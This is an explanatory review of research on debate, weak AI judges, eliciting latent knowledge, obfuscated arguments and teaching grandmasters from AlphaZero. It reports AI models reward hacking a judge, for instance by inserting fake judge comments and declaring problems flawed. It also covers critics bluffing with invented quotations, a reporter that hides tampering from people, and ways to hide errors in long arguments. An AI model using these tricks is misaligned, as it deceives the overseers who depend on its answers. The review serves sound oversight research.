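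Earlier debate training usually assigned each debater an answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for instance, used questions about a text, each with two possible answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model work out its own answers to competition mathematics problems.

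In this set-up, a *generator* writes a solution and a *critic* argues that it is wrong. A weaker model, the *judge*, reads both and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, for example, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family plays both generator and critic, and is trained in both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is not trained. On its own, the judge solves about two-thirds of the problems, slightly more than the generator does at the start, but the generator soon overtakes it.

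For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a generator with no critic, which is ordinary RLAIF. They also trained another on the true answers, to estimate how well a perfect judge would do. In the other runs, they used the true answers only for measurement.

They measured the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which uses four counts: correct answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and correct answers rejected (FN).

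MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge with a likelihood ratio of 1 has an MCC of 0. For the judge in the first worked example, whose likelihood ratio dropped from 3 to about 1.36, the MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.33 if right and wrong answers are equally common.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The generator's accuracy rose at first, then declined. It had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

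With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat the weak judge by 4.7 points, and adding the critic recovered 2.1 of them. With the unrounded figures:

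(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% figure is less certain than it looks because it relies on a single run on true answers, alongside three runs without a critic and four with a critic. If the run on true answers had peaked at 75.85%, the bottom of its estimated range, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of debate's lead, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

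The table also compares each method at its peak in training, which the researchers found using the true answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop and could easily train past the peak. Debate's stability therefore matters more than its two extra points, as Kenton and colleagues also say.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, produced a lower peak and eventually a steeper decline.

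The accuracy figures cover only final answers. A solution that reaches the right number through a false step, like the faulty factorisation that supported a true claim, counts as correct. The judge was also instructed to assess the final answer, so even after finding a false step it still had to work out whether that answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that a critic helped the generator get more answers right, but not that the generator's explanations became sounder.

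### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in such runs. They think the critic has a natural advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator has to write a solution that survives any attack.

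Kenton and colleagues therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it followed its reward instead, which depended on beating the generator.

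Limiting the length of critiques may protect the judge from one kind of mistake but expose it to another, because a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. A critic can point out a skipped step in one sentence but may need a page to show that an argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a real drawback, and they expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

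They compare their result with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a generator and a critic with a weaker judge. The generator's solutions also became more accurate in those experiments, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would first say that a solution looked correct, then call it wrong in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

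Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training only needs the judge to favour correct solutions over wrong ones. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones would often mislead people who relied on its verdicts. But its likelihood ratio is 4, so correct solutions still receive more reward on average. Learning stops only if the critic's bluffs work equally well against correct and wrong solutions.

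Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the other experiments could solve most of its problems before training, which left less for a generator or critic to learn. That may explain some of the difference. But in their own runs without a word limit, the critic also ended up exploiting the judge, so the two sets of experiments disagree less than their main results suggest.

With a weaker judge, the critic's behaviour got worse even under a word limit. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mainly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations or claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought the generator's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal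 judge, a reply had made no difference.

Another experiment suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on fixed solutions, using the true answers. When they rewarded it for correctly identifying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Convincing the judge was harder than identifying correct solutions, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or slow to change its mind.

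### When a critic helps at all

A critic can help only if it notices errors that the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without training any models. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for them. A weaker judge decided whether each solution was right, sometimes after also reading a critic's view. The critic had no assigned side, so it could agree or disagree with the solution.

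The table shows five pairings of a strong model and a judge. The score is *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
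|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.

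Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats its claims as something to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge alone. Those judges also checked less once they had the critic's claims, and tended to summarise them instead of testing them.

The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, but the critic made no difference in two of those pairings, so this advantage alone isn't enough for the critic to help.

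The conditions are a hypothesis based on only five pairings, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. The successful pairings also used more capable models. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

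A judge can meet that minimum without being able to solve the problem. The critic helped Gemini 3 Flash considerably, even though Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples, so a judge that can't find the rule can still test whether a proposed rule fits the examples.

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mostly by leading judges to reject more wrong solutions. Their false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with hearing only the solution's defender, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This pattern is useful for training because accepting a wrong solution reinforces the model's error, which is worse than failing to reward a correct solution. But with human judges, debate had mainly kept correct answers from being rejected.

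Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the generator did help a weakened judge, but their critic had learned to bluff, so the generator had more to expose. Elasky and colleagues did not reward their critics for winning, and when those critics were wrong, they usually endorsed a bad solution rather than inventing a flaw in a good one. The critics might not stay that honest if a developer rewarded them for winning.

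### Explanations that make a judge more lenient

A model doesn't need training to write explanations that sway an AI judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested 14 models that can read images as judges. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and said whether the answer was right. The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied only the explanation, which another model wrote. We can calculate how often the judges accepted each kind of answer from their average rejection rates.

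| Explanation shown | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 1.33 |
| Ordinary justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 1.24 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% | 1.24 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 1.25 |

An ordinary justification misled the judges as much as the deliberately persuasive arguments. Those arguments used 41 techniques, from threats to dense information, and the more rhetorical ones worked no better than the rest. The effect seems to depend on the text supporting the particular answer being judged. Vague text that could accompany any answer made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

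The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 13 points. Anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this, because the judges also accepted more correct answers and their accuracy fell by less than two points.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate a judge who has become worse at telling answers apart from one who has become more lenient. It uses two quantities, where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve:

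d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

A higher d′ means that the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means that the judge accepts more readily. Calculated from the average rates for ordinary justifications, d′ is 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while c drops from −0.46 to −0.84. When the researchers analyzed each judge separately, they also found a clear drop in c and no clear change in d′. The judges had lowered their standard for accepting, which made their acceptance weaker evidence of correctness.

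If leniency is the problem, stricter instructions should help, and on average they did. Ten of the judges rejected wrong answers about 25% more often when told to decide conservatively, and 13% more often when told to answer the question themselves first, than they did with persuasive explanations alone. But the results varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point, so a developer would have to test it on the particular judge.

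Knowing the answer protected judges only partly. Judges answered 93.2% of a set of easy questions correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was given, but only 77% when a persuasive one was included. In another test, drawing a red box around the object named in the answer made judges accept still more wrong answers, although the box showed only where the object was. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted explanations in the main test, but Luna was misled on a second set of questions.

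### From AI judges to people

Of these studies, only Kirchner et al. asked people to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. used only AI judges. In the study of image-reading judges, people rated how readable and coherent the explanations were, but nothing suggests that the explanations they rated highly would have misled them less.

The main evidence that the training transfers to people is that contractors found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as training went on, although training had used only a small AI verifier. This surprised Kirchner and colleagues. The pilot with the sneaky prover also suggests transfer, since errors that were harder for the verifier to catch seemed harder for people to catch too. If both results hold, the method produces more readable solutions along with a model skilled at hiding mistakes, and a developer would have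 to keep the two separate.

The same pilot also produced evidence against transfer from AI checkers to people. Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover on the verifier's score alone, retraining the verifier each round on the prover's right and wrong solutions. The verifier became harder to fool in several tests, but people were not significantly better at judging the solutions. With ten participants and a flawed design, the pilot could easily have missed an improvement. Still, a developer can't assume that a better AI checker leads to explanations that people check better.

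Some tricks that worked on AI judges would probably fail with people. Few readers would accept a solution because it contained a line saying that the judge is convinced. Other tricks, such as an authoritative tone, also work on people in a hurry. Removing the tricks that fool only machines wouldn't make explanations safer for human readers.

The contractors were also checking school arithmetic, which most adults could work through with enough time, so the 45-second limit stood in for a lack of ability. A clearer layout helps people who are short of time, but it may not help in the harder case that matters most, where the checker couldn't follow the argument however long they had.

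Debate training adds a further difficulty because the person who finally uses the system never sees the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the generator's first solution and discard the critic. They expect people to design the rules and audit the results, while AI models give the verdicts during training. An auditor would therefore read solutions from a generator that had learned to convince an AI judge despite a critic's objections. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether people find those solutions easier to check. Late in debate training, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

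## Why approval fails when the reader cannot check the answer

Nearly all the experiments on debate and on training with a checker used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so they could tell when a judge approved of something false. A developer who doesn't know the answers can train a system only on what people believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether a system trained that way would tell people things it had worked out that they couldn't see themselves.

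### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the vault has too many sensors and moving parts for them to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The system searches through many plans and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate as good.

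People who judge a plan by its camera footage give a good rating to a plan that stops a thief, but also to one that lets a thief hang a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and leave with the real one. The predictor can reliably forecast the footage from the second plan only if its computation takes the picture into account, so the system has the information that the diamond is gone, while the people rating the footage do not.

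More cameras would stop simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A more capable system might find a way around the extra cameras too, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Developers would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they add a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's computation. They train it on cases that people fully understand, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious on camera. They hope it will keep answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

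Two kinds of reporter could pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into words, while a *human simulator* estimates what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
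| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| The thief takes the diamond behind a picture of it | Diamond is there | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

Of the two reporters, the direct translator is faithful because it reports what the system's computation contains, while the human simulator gives the most plausible answer possible because it tells people what they already believe. People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. The reporters differ only in the third case, where people would supply the wrong label, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

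### Why the human simulator may be easier to learn

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. It might produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already computed what is going on and the reporter only has to express it. But two things could favour the human simulator.

The first reason training can favour the human simulator is that labels contain mistakes. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, the direct translator agrees with 990 labels, while the human simulator agrees with all 1,000 because it copies the mistakes. Training that rewards agreement would then prefer the human simulator. The problem can also arise without labelling mistakes, and most of the report assumes perfect labels.

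The second is the gap between the system's concepts and ours. A person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A predictor might record what is at every point in space. Translating between these is easy, because you can find where the diamond is and see which description fits. But a predictor that represents the world as atoms, or as patterns people have no name for, needs a longer translation, with no obvious limit on its length. The effort of simulating a person stays the same, because it depends only on how people think. So if the predictor's model of the world is large and strange enough, the human simulator becomes simpler to learn than the translation. ARC described this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

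### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test remedies in a theoretical game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker tries to describe a possible situation in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter. One convincing counterexample defeats the method, even if the situation is unlikely.

Some remedies train the reporter on labels that are right even when an observer would be fooled. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to deceive observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and loses reward, but one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100, matches every label. That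 second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics people don't know.

AI assistants could first teach people the relevant physics. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that debate or a similar method produces assistants that honestly explain whatever they discover. Even then, training a network to predict something may cost far less than training one to explain it in a way people understand. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much cheaper to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. If so, assistants trained on a similar budget would still leave people unable to understand everything the predictor uses.

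A more speculative remedy is to search directly for the model of the world that would help people make the best predictions, then have them adopt it. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was there.

Other remedies accept that both reporters match the labels, and penalise some feature that only the human simulator ought to have.

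| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts seems simpler than simulating a person's whole model of the world | With a large enough predictor, translating is more complicated |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to reason as a person would | The reasoning required in training may be easy |
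| Use of the predictor's late results | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera shows | A thief disables the camera first and steals only if nobody can notice, so what people will believe is settled before what happens |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, as a dictionary fits one language, while a simulator needs only the footage | A simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
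| Inconsistency between cases | Reporting tampering only when it is visible leaves suspicious patterns | A reporter can learn to look consistent to the people checking |

None of the counterexamples shows that a remedy would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues call their argument about consistency far from watertight and think a penalty on computing time might work with cleverly chosen training data. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

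The report shows that, in principle, good performance where people's labels are right can't guarantee honesty elsewhere, because an honest reporter and a human simulator fit those labels equally well. It doesn't measure how often real training produces a human simulator instead of an honest reporter. It also assumes an idealized predictor that reasons with a tidy network of probabilities, and Christiano and colleagues expect real systems to be messier.

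Later work suggests that models often contain information worth extracting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right, and that researchers can recover truth-related information from a model's internal activity without labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) extends ARC's approach to language models. But a probe did little better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF, so the information may be hard to extract when it is needed.

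*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also proposes training the model to answer under oversight of varying quality, then asking it in use to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. The original worry still applies, because the model might infer what an extremely careful person would believe, which is wrong only when even careful people are fooled.

### An error that nobody can find

The report assumed that debate could produce honest assistants. A year earlier, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) had given a reason to doubt this. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning, but each had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so the problems were probably too hard for them. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't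 locate, even when both knew that the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

A calculation shows why such an argument is hard to attack. Suppose it has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An argument can have so many steps that it probably contains an error, even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will most likely find it correct. An honest opponent who can't locate the error can only point out that 1% chance, which sounds like quibbling.

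| Chance that each step is right | All right, 10 steps | All right, 100 steps | All right, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To judge the 100-step argument, the judge would have to know whether each step is 99% or 99.99% reliable, and few people can distinguish that finely. Barnes and Christiano found that judges in the physics debates often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step of the honest argument to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

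Spot checks don't help much either. If exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, checking 10 of them at random finds it only 10% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the judge has to check 95 steps, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

The 37% figure depends on errors in different steps being independent. If one misunderstanding tends to cause several errors, more arguments will be free of errors, and the faulty ones will be easier to catch. A dishonest debater can instead deliberately hide a single error among many claims.

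Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can defend a false conclusion, F. The debater picks a claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because formal logic treats an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, using new claims that are also about 50% likely. That gives four assertions, of which exactly one is false. After seven rounds there are 128, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one, and neither debater knows which it is.

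In the earlier debate about the number of primes below 1,024, the opponent won because it could always tell which half of the range had been miscounted. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which the opponent can't tell where the error is. Computers can quickly prove that a certain very large number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A debater who claims the number is prime can say that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows at least one of these statements is false, but reliably identifying which, each time the range is split, would amount to factoring the number.

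This example is easier to deal with than the physics debates, because the honest side might convince a judge that its own proof is much easier to check than a claim about factors. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't work either, since honest arguments can be just as long and can also fail because of one bad step.

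Asking whether an argument reflects how the debater reached the conclusion doesn't help either. An expert may rely on intuition built up over hundreds of physics problems, and a lay judge can't check that intuition. To persuade the judge, the expert has to construct a longer argument from simpler facts. That argument is a rationalization, even though the expert is honest and the answer is right.

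The problem also undermines the original theory of debate, which assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic limits, a judge can generally trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Debate could still help people evaluate arguments too long for them to read, but not the enormous ones it could handle in the original theory.

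The physics debates show that people can build such arguments, but not how often AI systems would. The debates covered a limited set of problems, and Barnes and Christiano report no success rate. According to a reply below their post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

### Putting a probability on each claim

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscated arguments by having debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge needs to look at only a small part of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep debates short by requiring the opponent only to say how likely each claim is, rather than to find the error.

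1. The *prover* answers a question, and the *estimator* gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that are supposed to settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

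The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 90% chance, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 60%. A prover that had said 90% was too high gains 0.3 points on average, and one that had said it was too low loses 0.3. The protocol multiplies these amounts by a factor that grows each round, and the estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. The prover also starts with a small reward, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

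Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims of which exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance and still give the conclusion no chance at all, because it is certain that one of them is false. (If the errors were independent, the same figures would imply a 37% chance.) The prover might pick a subclaim and call 99% too low. It would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other:

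0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Calling 99% too high also gives an average of zero. The prover could gain only by knowing where the error was, so hiding the error from everyone no longer helps it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. They use ρ to measure how fragile an argument is, and the number of rounds in the debate depends on *d*.

- On almost every question, an honest prover that can answer all of its own subclaims earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. This holds only if its argument is stable enough.
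- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most *p*/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, where *p* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more.

If we ignore the small errors, a prover that answers 80% of questions correctly gets at most 80% of the reward that an honest prover can guarantee itself. A prover trained to maximize its reward should therefore answer almost all questions correctly. The second result holds only on average, so it is weaker than the soundness that Kirchner and colleagues wanted.

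The second result also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure in the proof requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator another way.

### What stability demands of an argument

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, however those errors are combined,

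P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. This makes ρ equal to 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study produces at most a 4% chance that the majority changes. In a 100-step proof that needs every step, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step can then make the conclusion certain to be wrong, if there is always exactly one faulty step.

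This requirement exists because the estimator can also be dishonest. Given a flawless 100-step proof, it could call the conclusion false and give every step a 99% chance of being correct. At any step the prover checked, the estimate would be only one percentage point off. An honest estimator facing an obfuscated argument would give the same probabilities, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases. It therefore rejects fragile arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a correct argument the safer mistake.

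Fragility also makes training slower. The protocol needs roughly ρᵈ debates to produce a useful training signal, while picking subclaims at random needs about *q*ᵈ, where *d* is the number of rounds and *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ρ = 4 and ten subclaims in each of three rounds, that is about 64 debates instead of 1,000. But if a claim depends on all its subclaims, ρ equals *q* and the protocol needs about as many debates as random selection. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim.

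The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the original version for other researchers, and Barnes replied in the discussion below it. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the physics debates. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can keep the judge from being fooled by ignoring both. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why the result wasn't a bigger advance, since it shows that the harm from obfuscation can be limited to the judge missing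 some correct answers.

Nobody knows how often important questions have stable arguments, so it is unclear how much the need for them limits prover-estimator debate. Barnes thought that the debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, and that her recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. Because one bad step ruins a mathematical proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs with a program such as Lean and using prover-estimator debate for less exact claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, still describes prover-estimator debate as avoiding obfuscated arguments only for questions that can be broken down in a sufficiently stable way.

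The protocol also depends on how well a person judges the last claim. If people consistently overrate cheerful claims, for example, a prover can steer the debate towards one. Irving called such systematic errors a big issue. He also said the estimator must have access to whatever the prover knows, which is plausible when both are copies of one model but fails when the prover is stronger.

Even a protocol without these limits would leave part of the diamond problem unsolved. Barnes points out that a model may have learned things for which there is no argument that people could follow. The vault's predictor might use patterns learned from millions of recordings to detect that the diamond is gone, without any chain of subclaims that a judge could check.

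## Explanations of superhuman results that can be tested another way

People may be able to test a system's work even when it has no argument they can follow. They can study examples of what it does and see whether they perform better afterwards, run a proof through a checking program, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. The results of these tests don't depend on how convincing the system's explanation sounds.

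### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's play

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the program's network for ideas that human players didn't have. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

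They represented each idea, or *concept*, as a direction in the network's internal activity. Before moving, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations and settles on the one it rates highest. The researchers recorded the network's activity at each position *t* along the chosen line (z⁺ₜ) and along a worse one (z⁻ₜ). They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

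v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every position *t* in the line

The product v · z is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its weight in *v*. If it is consistently higher along the better line, *v* may represent a goal of AlphaZero's play. The researchers didn't have to name these ideas in advance, and they found ones that AlphaZero's play avoided by looking for a consistently lower product instead.

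This method also finds patterns that apply to only one position and ideas that are already familiar, so the researchers filtered the results. To test whether another player could learn a concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating that concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

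To check for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so some player may already have had the idea.

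Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that covered three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
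| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts by showing only positions and moves, without persuasive prose or names for the concepts, partly to avoid the ways a written explanation can go wrong. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, before retreating it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

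The researchers describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic goals. That would fit many chess plans, and they admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before and two of four after, so examples can apparently teach something that nobody has managed to put into words.

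### How much the grandmasters' scores show

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest, though they call the result only a proof of concept.

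The study also describes no comparison group of players who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, or nothing at all, between the two rounds. The grandmasters may have improved because they had practised this kind of puzzle or learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for ideas that aren't obvious. They assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, which prevents a deliberate difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept in each round, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

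The student network experiment did include a comparison group, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more than this group on positions involving the concept, but they also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit wasn't specific to the concept. A similar experiment with people would train one group on the selected positions and another on random ones, then test both on new puzzles of each kind.

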